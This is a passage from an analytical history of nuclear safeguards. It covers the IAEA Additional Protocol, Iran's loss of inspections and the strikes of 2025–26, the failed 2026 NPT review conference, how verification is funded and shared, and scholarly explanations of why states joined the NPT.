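After Iraq, the IAEA first used powers it already had. From 1992 it asked states for a plant's design as soon as they decided to build it. Wider access needed new legal authority, so a committee of member states negotiated the Model Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it in May 1997.

| Subject | Comprehensive safeguards agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
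|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | No declaration of mines | Location, status and capacity |
| Buildings on a nuclear site | Declared facilities | Every building on the site |
| Research without nuclear material | Nothing | Fuel-cycle research that the government funds or controls, and a reasonable effort to report private work on enrichment and reprocessing |
| Equipment | Nothing | Who makes certain listed items and on what scale, and exports of others |
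| Future plans | New plants | General plans for the next ten years |
| Routine access | Strategic points in declared facilities | Also any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there |

The row on buildings deals directly with Tuwaitha. Away from nuclear sites, the IAEA must usually raise a question or inconsistency and let the state explain before asking for access. It may name any place in the country and take swipe samples there. If the state cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring place or by other means. The IAEA therefore cannot search a country at will, but it no longer has to wait for evidence that nuclear material is present.

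A company can protect its secrets through what the Protocol calls managed access. Staff may cover equipment, switch off screens or agree on a route through the building, as long as inspectors can still resolve the question they came to investigate. The IAEA must also keep strict rules on confidential information.

Resistance had several sources, and Rosenthal and colleagues give most weight to a division between states that wanted a stronger IAEA and states that wanted to spare their industries cost and disruption. The IAEA had once proposed that states report both imports and exports of equipment and that the agency verify them. Under the final text, states report exports, and nobody checks them systematically. The equipment lists leave out tools for making the weapon itself and goods that also have ordinary industrial uses. These omissions matter because Iraq had bought much of what it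 needed as ordinary industrial goods.

Equal treatment was an issue, as it had been for West Germany in 1967. Rosenthal and colleagues think the Protocol would have failed if the nuclear-weapon states had not agreed to apply some of it to themselves. The United States accepted all the measures, though it can exclude places for national security reasons. China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states.

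No state has to accept the Protocol. By March 2009, 90 parties to the NPT had it in force, and by the end of 2024 about 140 states did. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria still did not. Brazil has long objected to taking on new duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons, and it wants to protect its centrifuge design. Egypt refuses to accept the Protocol as long as Israel remains outside the NPT.

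The Protocol has brought at least one secret experiment to light. After South Korea's Protocol came into force in 2004, the government disclosed that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier. But a government with more to hide can decline to join. Libya and Syria had no Protocol in force when they pursued their secret programmes, and outsiders discovered both before the IAEA did.

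### Iran's extra inspections and their end

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then found that Iran had concealed uranium imports and experiments for years. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003. According to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and in February 2006 decided to report it to the Security Council. Iran then stopped applying the Protocol, and the Council imposed sanctions from December 2006.

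In 2015 Iran made a deal with the five nuclear-weapon states and Germany. Iran agreed to cap enrichment at 3.67 per cent, reduce its stock of uranium and accept the Additional Protocol again. Inspectors could visit its enrichment plants daily. They also monitored uranium ore and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which ordinary safeguards do not cover. To supply a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have had to divert both ore and parts without being seen. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission with a majority of Western governments could order it to let inspectors in. The whole procedure could take no more than 24 days.

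The deal also had an unusual way around the veto. If one party complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would have restored the sanctions. The arrangement was temporary because the Security Council resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), was to lapse ten years after the deal's adoption.

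President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the IAEA's access to its centrifuge workshops, and that April it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* estimated that by late 2024 Iran could have produced enough uranium for one bomb in two weeks or less. Building a warhead would have taken another several months to more than a year.

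On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at the time of the first attack. This stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. For every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, enrichment to 60 per cent removes about 988 atoms of uranium-238, and further enrichment to 90 per cent removes only about 4 more.

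The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. An agreement signed in Cairo in September set out how inspections could resume, and the IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany had used the 2015 mechanism to restore United Nations sanctions, a step that Iran, Russia and China called invalid. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

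The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By June, according to the IAEA, inspectors had regained access to only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr power station. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA did not know exactly where it was.

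Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, a Persian version of the IAEA's November report, records a memorandum that Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed on 17 June. The memorandum envisaged diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Trump declared it over.

On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) states that the Statute had required the Board to report its June 2025 finding, but that the Board had delayed doing so to give Iran more time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) considered new sanctions unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

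In November 2026 the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. In a report quoted in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, it called the lack of information and access "a matter of serious proliferation concern". The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but its inspectors had not seen Iran's for seventeen months. This gap is not evidence that Iran is making a bomb.

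Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks. *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, describes growing calls to reconsider membership of the treaty, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader.

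Iran has a serious point. In 1946 the Soviet Union had reason to fear that a survey of its plants would become a list of targets, and in 2025 two nuclear-armed states bombed plants under inspection. Other governments may now wonder whether accepting inspection protects them from attack. But Iran had cut back access four years before the first strikes, and had failed to explain the uranium traces even before that. Western intelligence services had also watched the main sites for years, so the attackers probably did not need inspectors' reports to find them.

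### A third review without agreement

The dispute over Iran also left the NPT's review conference in New York without a final document when it ended on 22 May 2026. Parties adopt these documents by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and complained that the president of the conference had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to a decision.

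He had already produced four drafts, each meant to satisfy more delegations. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the last one no longer mentioned Iran's non-compliance or North Korea's weapons. It also no longer included a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February.

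The two previous conferences failed as well. In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each failure to deadlock over a single regional issue and concludes that the conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) agrees that Iran was the main cause but suggests that another dispute might have wrecked the conference anyway. Russia, China and Iran blocked even an agreement on how to run future reviews. The cuts to the draft support Chatham House's view, since several had nothing to do with Iran.

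Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), an assessment for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the treaty's three main subjects. Do Hung Viet called a third failure disastrous. But the treaty remains in force whether or not a review succeeds, and most non-nuclear-weapon states still want it. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* notes that a large majority of them were ready to accept the final draft, even though it had weakened much of what they wanted on disarmament.

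### Detection, enforcement and the states without the bomb

| Case | What inspectors found | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1974 | They had no access to the reactor | Exporters tightened their rules, and India kept its programme |
| Iraq, to 1991 | They missed the secret programme | The Security Council ordered its destruction after a war fought over Kuwait |
| North Korea, from 1992 | They exposed a false declaration within months | A deal froze plutonium production for eight years, then failed |
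| Libya, to 2003 | They missed the secret programme | Britain and the United States negotiated its surrender |
| Syria, to 2007 | They missed what was very likely a reactor | Israel bombed it |
| Iran, from 2003 | They documented past concealment and, from 2021, each loss of access | Sanctions and a deal limited the programme for some years, and two states later bombed it |

Inspectors failed to detect secret nuclear work in Iraq, Libya and Syria, none of which had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. In North Korea after 1993, the failure was in enforcement. Iran has involved both problems. Inspectors learned of Natanz from others, and although governments had ample warning from 2003, they could not agree for long on how to respond. Wider inspection powers would help little with that disagreement. No comparable secret programme has been found in a state with a Protocol in force.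 This is encouraging but weak evidence that the Protocol works, since such a programme could exist undetected.

Most other states kept their promise. The treaty has 191 parties by the usual count (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025, *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*), and five of them are nuclear-weapon states. Of the other 186, only North Korea is known to have built a bomb after joining. South Africa built six, dismantled them and then joined in 1991. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy had feared.

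NTI's *Risky Business* credits the NPT and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. That is too generous if it counts every state without a bomb, because most of the treaty's 186 non-nuclear members never had the means or the wish to build one. The harder cases are the few dozen states with the industry to do it. Inspectors in Japan, Germany and Sweden have found no diversion of nuclear material to weapons in half a century, so those countries' neighbours have not had to rely on promises alone.

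## What verification cost and who paid

The inspectors who have found no diversion in Japan, Germany and Sweden belong to a small organisation. In 2023 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other places that keep nuclear material. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days on this work, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains that this count includes travel and rest. The total averages about 11 days per site for the year, or about 38 people in the field worldwide on an average day.

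The number of sites has since risen without an increase in visits. The Egyptian news site Elbalad, summarising the statement for 2025, reports nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 sites. Equipment does much of the monitoring between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images for the same year.

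### The bill in money

Safeguards are now the IAEA's largest item of spending, but they were a minor one when the NPT entered into force. The figures below are rounded and reliable only to an order of magnitude. They cover the regular budget and exclude voluntary contributions from member states.

| | About 1970 | About 1990 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards budget | A little over $1 million | $55 million | €155 million |
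| In 2023 dollars | $10 million | $130 million | $170 million |
| Inspectors | A few dozen at most | 200 | Under 300 |

Most of the growth came in the first twenty years, when the treaty brought the nuclear industries of Western Europe and Japan under inspection. By 1990 the IAEA was responsible for about 900 sites and spent roughly 10,000 person-days a year inspecting them. That figure can't be compared directly with the 14,000 calendar-days of 2023, because calendar-days can include travel, while person-days count only time inside a plant.

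Adjusted for American consumer prices, the cost per site was about $140,000 in 1990 and $130,000 in 2023, which is little change given the rounding. The IAEA now safeguards more than 200,000 significant quantities of material, each of which might be enough for a bomb, so it spends less than $850 a year on each. This average doesn't show how much costs differ by type of material. Most of the material is plutonium still inside used fuel, which is much cheaper to monitor than plutonium in a reprocessing plant.

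Safeguards cost very little relative to the size of the nuclear industry they cover. If the non-nuclear-weapon states had added the full cost to the price of their nuclear electricity in 2023, customers would have paid about 0.02 US cents more per kilowatt-hour. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General from 1997 to 2009, used to compare the safeguards budget with that of the Vienna police.

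### How members share it

Members' compulsory contributions, which pay for inspections, follow the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. That scale depends mainly on the size of a country's economy, and not at all on how many nuclear plants it has or how often inspectors visit them.

The five nuclear-weapon states together pay about half of the IAEA's regular budget, and the United States alone pays about a quarter. In 2023 the IAEA inspected only ten facilities in those five countries. These states therefore carry much of the financial cost while avoiding almost all of the inspections, which would be a heavier burden for them than the money.

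When the safeguards budget began to grow, poorer members objected to paying even their small shares. Many had no nuclear plants to inspect. They had joined for help with medicine, farming and power, which depended on voluntary contributions, whereas members had to pay for inspections. In 1971 the General Conference agreed to limit what poorer members paid towards safeguards, an arrangement known as shielding, and richer members made up the difference.

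Shielding cost the richer members little. Suppose the poorer members would normally owe 10 per cent of the bill and shielding halves their share. The others then pay 95 per cent instead of 90, an increase of less than 6 per cent. In return, the poorer members had less reason to vote against a larger inspectorate. The relief became awkward as some shielded countries grew richer, and in 2000 the General Conference began to phase it out over many years.

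### Eighteen years of frozen budgets

From 1985 to 2003 the main contributors held the IAEA to "zero real growth", meaning that its budget rose only with prices and exchange rates. They applied the same policy to other United Nations bodies, so it wasn't a judgement on safeguards in particular. The budget in dollars rose in the late 1980s, but largely because the dollar had lost nearly half its value against the Austrian schilling, in which the IAEA paid many of its bills.

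The IAEA's workload grew in the 1990s as South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, Ukraine and Kazakhstan brought their nuclear material under comprehensive safeguards. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme added the task of looking for undeclared activity. The IAEA coped by using more cameras and remote instruments, delaying equipment replacement, and asking for donations. Several governments ran support programmes that supplied instruments, training and experts. This help was valuable, but it was a poor basis for hiring inspectors because donors choose what to pay for and can stop at any time.

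Developing countries also resisted budgets that raised spending on inspection without raising spending on technical aid. A government that wanted more inspectors therefore had to expect to pay for more aid as well. In 2003 the members finally agreed on a substantial real increase in the budget, most of it for safeguards.

The pressure on resources has since returned. The IAEA told its members in 2024 that agreements, material and sites had all increased in recent years while its financial resources "have not risen commensurately". Closing old plants does not quickly reduce the work, because inspectors must keep returning until they have confirmed that a plant can no longer be used. Elbalad reports that Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, again mentioned limited resources when the 2025 results came out.

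### Costs outside the budget

Under the 1971 rules, the IAEA and the state each pay for their own duties. The IAEA reimburses a state only for extraordinary expenses that the IAEA requested and agreed in advance to cover. Its budget therefore excludes what operators spend on keeping accounts and receiving inspectors, and nobody publishes a worldwide total of that spending.

Stock-taking is probably the most expensive part. In a plant that handles powder or liquid, staff may have to stop production, clean out the equipment and measure what is there. If a fuel factory with an output worth $500,000 a day stops for four days, it delays or loses $2 million of production, about fifteen times what the IAEA spends on an average site in a year. Safeguards account for only part of that, since the owner of valuable and dangerous material would take stock anyway, though perhaps less often and at times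 that suited the factory rather than the inspectors.

Verification also requires work from national accounting offices. In Japan, 2,177 holders of nuclear material and related goods filed 4,958 accounting reports in 2025, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026). The authority also spent 144 person-days inspecting 127 sites, including days on which its staff accompanied IAEA inspectors. Japan and the IAEA jointly run a laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant (Shimizu, 2026, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). The country under inspection therefore helps run the laboratory that checks its samples, which do not have to leave the plant.

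Some countries put this burden back on the IAEA. The IAEA reports that a few states still have no national accounting system, though their agreements require one, and that some national offices lack the staff, the legal powers or enough independence from the plants they oversee. The IAEA's bookkeeping costs stay low only when states keep their own records competently, because it has to spend money sorting out their errors. In 2023 it finished a two-year trial of a training programme in seven countries, which involved 96 visits, courses and other activities.

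Western Europe paid for two sets of inspectors, who often did the same work in the same plant. By the early 1990s Euratom employed roughly as many inspectors for a dozen countries as the IAEA did for the world. Euratom's members could have avoided the duplicate expense from the start by giving up its inspectors, but they had negotiated for years to keep them, partly because they feared espionage. In 1992 the two organisations agreed to share instruments and laboratory work and to send only one inspector where one was enough.

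### The costs that nobody can add up

The other four burdens have no common unit. The table sets out who carried them, who did not, and what came in return.

| Burden | Who paid | Who was exempt or paid less | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to sites | Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, with more places open under an Additional Protocol; Iran accepted the most from 2016 to 2021 | The nuclear-weapon states, apart from plants they offer; India, Israel and Pakistan, apart from listed items | Fuel and equipment from abroad, and similar inspection of their neighbours |
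| Commercial secrets | Mainly West Germany and Japan, whose firms built or sold advanced plants | Soviet industry at first entirely; American and British firms until their governments' offers took effect | Limits on where inspectors go, the right to reject an inspector, and a role for Euratom or the national system |
| Weapon options | States with the industry to build a bomb, such as Sweden, West Germany and Japan; South Africa gave up finished bombs | The five nuclear-weapon states; India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined | The same promise from others, American protection for allies, and a right to leave |
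| Unequal status | Every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT | The five nuclear-weapon states | A promise of disarmament talks, regular conferences, and a right to peaceful technology |

How much each state gave up depended heavily on where it started. A country with no reactors and no plans for a bomb had no weapons option to renounce and no plants to open to inspectors. It still accepted a lower status than the nuclear powers, which was the main concession for most of the treaty's members. In West Germany, the treaty affected an export industry and an ongoing debate about nuclear weapons. In Sweden, it ended a weapons project that had already lost its support.

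What states got in return also varied. Japan and West Germany gave up more than most, but they already had an American security guarantee and kept it after signing. Sweden received no new protection, and the non-aligned countries got only the Security Council resolution of 1968.

The superpowers gave up little. Mainly, the United States dropped its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, and the Soviet Union dropped its objection to American warheads in West Germany. Both gained a world with fewer nuclear rivals, and they gained more relative to what they gave up than any other party did.

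India stayed out of the NPT and kept its weapon option and its uninspected plants, but from the mid-1970s until 2008 it had poor access to foreign nuclear technology. Israel and Pakistan have no exemption like the one India won. Like India, they accept inspection of particular items, under agreements that restrict the use of those items more than the NPT would. The IAEA noted in its 1989 study of the Middle East that these older agreements rule out any military use, explosive or not, whereas a country with a comprehensive agreement may withdraw material from inspection to fuel a submarine.

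Governments occasionally showed how they weighed these burdens against money. In 1957 France told Canada that it would accept Canadian controls on uranium if the price was lower than that of uranium without controls. Canada refused to give a discount because it saw inspection as a normal condition of sale. In the long dispute over Euratom, by contrast, the West German government held up the Non-Proliferation Treaty over secrets, status and the weapon option, and its share of the IAEA's budget played almost no part.

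### Whether verification was cheap, or states bought little of it

There is good evidence that checking declared material is cheap. Seals and random samples spare inspectors most of the measuring, and states do the bookkeeping at their own expense. Verification has also become cheaper where governments cooperate. Once the IAEA has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, it can reduce routine inspections at the declared plants, and it did so in 70 countries for some or all of 2023. Shimizu told the Board that Japan has received that conclusion every year since 2004.

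The opposite reading starts from what the founders thought necessary. The American consultants of 1946 thought one diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, while the IAEA now has about 38 people in the field on an average day. Cameras and better instruments explain part of the difference, but the consultants also wanted inspectors to question staff and keep track of scientists, which the IAEA does not routinely do.

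Ozga (2001) argues in *The Principles of Nuclear Control* that governments knowingly chose a weaker system. They let states keep owning their nuclear plants, subject to inspection. Planners in the 1940s had examined and rejected this approach, but governments adopted it because it protected national sovereignty and most countries would accept it. Officials understood that the compromises would do damage but thought an imperfect system was better than none. In the early 1960s, some in Washington regarded IAEA inspection as a stopgap until there was a disarmament agreement. Ozga adds that when the system failed to reassure everyone, some governments acted alone. Part of the cost of control then moved into the budgets of intelligence services, customs offices and air forces, where no one counts it as verification spending.

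The results for 2025 fit this reading better than the first. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA could conclude for only 75 that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use, according to Elbalad. For most of the rest, it reached that conclusion only for declared material. It could reach no conclusion about eleven states whose old agreements, meant for countries with very little nuclear material, give inspectors almost no right to check how much they have. Many of the states without the full conclusion have no significant nuclear industry, so the share of countries exaggerates the gap, but Iran is also one of the states without it.

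More money would have improved the verification of declared material somewhat. Inspectors visited less often than their own goals required, partly for lack of funds. With the much lower threshold for plutonium that Cochran favours, they would have to check about 3.3 times as many cans in a store of 100. If the whole safeguards budget rose in that proportion, which is surely too much, it would reach about $560 million a year, a fraction of the price of one large power reactor. Governments that build such reactors could have afforded this at any time.

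Lack of money was seldom what kept inspectors from finding undeclared activity. Ten times as many inspectors at Tuwaitha would have counted the same fuel and had no more right to enter the buildings next door. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, which hurt verification at its enrichment plants, and the agency could not replace them without Iran's consent, whatever its budget. Governments limited inspectors' time and access, including through the cap that industrial states wrote into the 1971 rules, to protect secrets, sovereignty and the smooth running of their plants.

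So the first reading is right about correctness and the second about completeness. States gave up little for a fairly reliable check on what they had declared. A better check on what they had not declared would mainly have required them to give inspectors more access, and most states thought that was too much to accept until the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

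## Why states agreed

Nearly every government eventually joined the NPT, though many disliked its terms. The usual explanation is that the world accepted controls out of fear, after Hiroshima showed what nuclear weapons do and the superpowers realised that a war would destroy them both.

The IAEA opened almost twelve years after Hiroshima, and the NPT entered into force almost twenty-five years after it, so the shock of the bombing doesn't fully explain why states agreed. Governments discussed a plan in 1946, while the shock was fresh, but it failed. When delegates approved the IAEA's Statute in October 1956, only three states had the bomb. The United States was far ahead, with about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1957. The spread of weapons was not yet a standard topic. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017),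 a set of reviews of recent scholarship, that the records of the Statute conference run to hundreds of pages but use the word "proliferation" only once, in a warning about paperwork.

States may have agreed out of fear despite the delay, because treaties take time to negotiate. A better test than the delay is which states joined and when. Scholars have proposed three main explanations besides fear, and each implies that states would have joined in a different order.

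| Explanation | Who should join early | Who should join late | Who should stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of nuclear war | States most exposed to attack | States far from any likely war | States that feel safe |
| Superpower collusion | States that do not want the bomb | States that want it but face pressure from both superpowers | States that one superpower shields |
| American pressure and guarantees | Allies that trust American protection | Allies that doubt it, or can bargain | States without protection, or too useful to Washington to press |
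| Technology and a say in the rules | Countries that need foreign reactors and fuel | Countries that can largely supply themselves | Countries that can get technology without joining |

Most members gave up so little that they would probably have joined whichever of these explanations is correct. The useful cases for choosing between the explanations are therefore the few dozen states that could have built a bomb.

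### Fear of nuclear war

Fear of nuclear attack does not explain the order in which states joined the treaty. Japan, the only country to have suffered such an attack, ratified it in 1976. West Germany, a likely battlefield in any European war, ratified it in 1975, five years after neutral Sweden. India stayed out, partly because it feared China.

*Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that one school of thought on nuclear deterrence has failed to explain American non-proliferation policy. Many strategists believed that the certainty of retaliation makes nuclear states cautious, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz concluded that more of them "may be better". If the superpowers had agreed, they would have had little reason to stop other countries from arming.

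Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, gives a more persuasive account of fear, limited to the superpowers. While Soviet weapons could not reach American cities, the United States could place missiles with its allies, and even share some control of them, at little risk. Once the Soviet Union could strike back, an ally with some control of the missiles might start a war that destroyed American cities. In Nuti's view, the crises over Berlin and Cuba convinced both governments that they had to keep control of nuclear weapons in very few hands. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, gave a related reason in a 1964 statement that Selezneva quotes. He said that if small countries had nuclear weapons, the great powers would be more likely to be drawn into local wars.

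The United States did not turn to this policy as soon as it became vulnerable. After the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, it first offered its allies a larger share in nuclear weapons, and it held on to the plan for a NATO fleet for four years after the Cuban missile crisis. The French general Pierre Gallois even thought the United States should encourage its European allies to build bombs to keep the Soviet Union under pressure.

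Nuti can answer that the change was gradual. Soviet forces were still much smaller than American ones in 1962 and had grown considerably by 1966, when serious negotiations on the NPT began. Fear is therefore a good explanation of why the superpowers wanted a treaty in the mid-1960s, but it doesn't explain why other states accepted one.

### Collusion between the superpowers

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman try to combine two older views of the NPT. One is that the treaty was a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for technology and a promise of disarmament. The other is that it was a cartel, in which the nuclear powers imposed unequal rules on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman use game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to argue that neither view is complete without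 the other.

According to Maddux and Macdonald's reviewers, the argument is that most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will forgo the bomb if others do. A few want it anyway, and someone has to coerce them, because their neighbours may change their minds if they succeed. This is feasible only because most states need no coercion, and the superpowers have to do it together. If Washington alone punished an ally for seeking the bomb, Moscow could exploit the quarrel, perhaps by offering the ally support. Each superpower would hesitate to press its friends unless it expected the other not to take advantage.

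Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have promoted such a treaty in the 1950s but preferred to help selected allies. The Soviet Union promised to help China build a bomb, and the United States considered sharing nuclear weapons within NATO. Then France defied the United States and China broke with the Soviet Union, and both superpowers concluded that allies with their own bombs were hard to control.

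There is good evidence that they colluded. They settled the core articles in private, pressed other states to join, and generally did not help each other's troublesome allies to get nuclear weapons. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said "The treaty is directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany, and he thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension. West Germany ratified late, after pressure from both sides, as one would expect from the theory.

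The motive for the change is less certain. Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China caused it, because the main Soviet concern had always been Germany. The diplomat's remark supports him, but it also shows that collusion had limits, since the Soviet Union enforced the rule selectively. It did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China.

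Collusion between the superpowers also leaves much of the wider history unexplained. Röhrlich asks how it can account for the founding of the IAEA and the test ban of 1963, when both superpowers supposedly still saw advantages in arming some friends. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the American research institute CSIS, notes that China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined the treaty after the Cold War. The members also made the treaty permanent in 1995, when only one superpower was left.

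### American pressure and protection

Francis Gavin gives the United States alone a much larger role. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues that since 1945 it has tried to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among friends and enemies. Its methods have included treaties, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action. It wanted to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action, since a small state is harder to coerce once it has a bomb.

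The policy dates back to at least February 1956, when Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, told colleagues preparing for the IAEA negotiations that the aim was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" weapons programmes in other countries. Rebecca Davis Gibbons takes the argument furthest. According to NTI's notice for her book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, she attributes most states' support for the non-proliferation agreements to decades of American persuasion.

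West Germany and Japan fit this explanation well, since both relied on American protection and bargained before they joined. India fits too, because it did not trust the guarantee on offer and never joined.

A protected ally also gave up less by joining than it might seem. *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (Gavin, 2019) describes a range of positions between having no nuclear capability and having a secure arsenal. A country such as Japan could renounce the bomb but keep the industry and skills to build one if American protection ever failed.

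Other cases do not fit this pattern well. Britain and France built nuclear weapons even though they belonged to NATO, while Sweden joined the treaty early without belonging to an alliance. Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, although both were close to the United States. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller show that the United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from acquiring nuclear weapons, and when that failed, asked them not to test or reveal them. They see this as a continuation of the same policy. Nuti replies that other strategic aims came first whenever they conflicted with non-proliferation. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown said of the American objection to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

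Julia Macdonald, writing in the same forum, makes the deeper objection that Gavin's thesis is hard to disprove if sharing nuclear weapons with allies and refusing to share them both count as inhibition. His list of inhibition policies includes civil nuclear aid, American warheads in Europe and the NATO fleet. Hal Brands adds that for a country like West Germany, it is hard to separate the effect of an American promise from that of the American troops stationed there.

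Gavin is right that the United States made a greater effort than anyone else, but that doesn't show how much effect the effort had. Anyone who works mainly from American documents will naturally find American causes. *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, the Arms Control Association's review of Gibbons's book, finds the book's focus on American influence jarring when so many states have long complained about the treaty.

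### Technology and a say in the rules

In *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Röhrlich argues that decolonisation and the growing influence of poorer countries in the United Nations, as well as superpower relations, shaped the IAEA. Delegates from these countries wanted nuclear technology without discrimination or what they called "atomic colonialism". Brazil, for instance, tried from the start of the twelve-nation talks to have the Statute mention the needs of underdeveloped areas.

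Röhrlich also found that countries that mined uranium and countries that hoped for aid faced each other as rival blocs in the negotiations, and that the main division was often not between East and West. Americans and Soviets sometimes understood each other strikingly well.

This account explains the IAEA better than the other three do. Japan wanted reactors. India disliked safeguards but wanted help and influence over the rules. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to take part, since it did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy worldwide. None of these governments had to give up the option of nuclear weapons to join.

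The same offer explains much less about why states agreed to the NPT. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, from the German research institute SWP, treats an exclusive nuclear club as the treaty's strategic core and notes that the promises on peaceful energy and disarmament were added during the negotiations. Many governments did not think these promises made the deal fair. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

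Countries could also get nuclear technology without joining the treaty. Brazil, for example, made its 1975 deal with West Germany as a non-member. Staying out did not consistently restrict a country's access until exporters tightened their conditions of sale in 1992. Argentina and Brazil joined in the years that followed, which supports the explanation that states joined to get technology. But both had also moved from military to civilian rule in the 1980s, so the change in export rules was probably not the only cause.

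### Whether the treaty restrained anyone

These explanations cover why states joined, not whether membership then kept them from building bombs. The political scientist Richard Betts argued that it did not, and that the NPT is an effect of restraint rather than its cause. In his account, states sign if they do not want the bomb and stay out if they do, so the treaty only separates the two groups.

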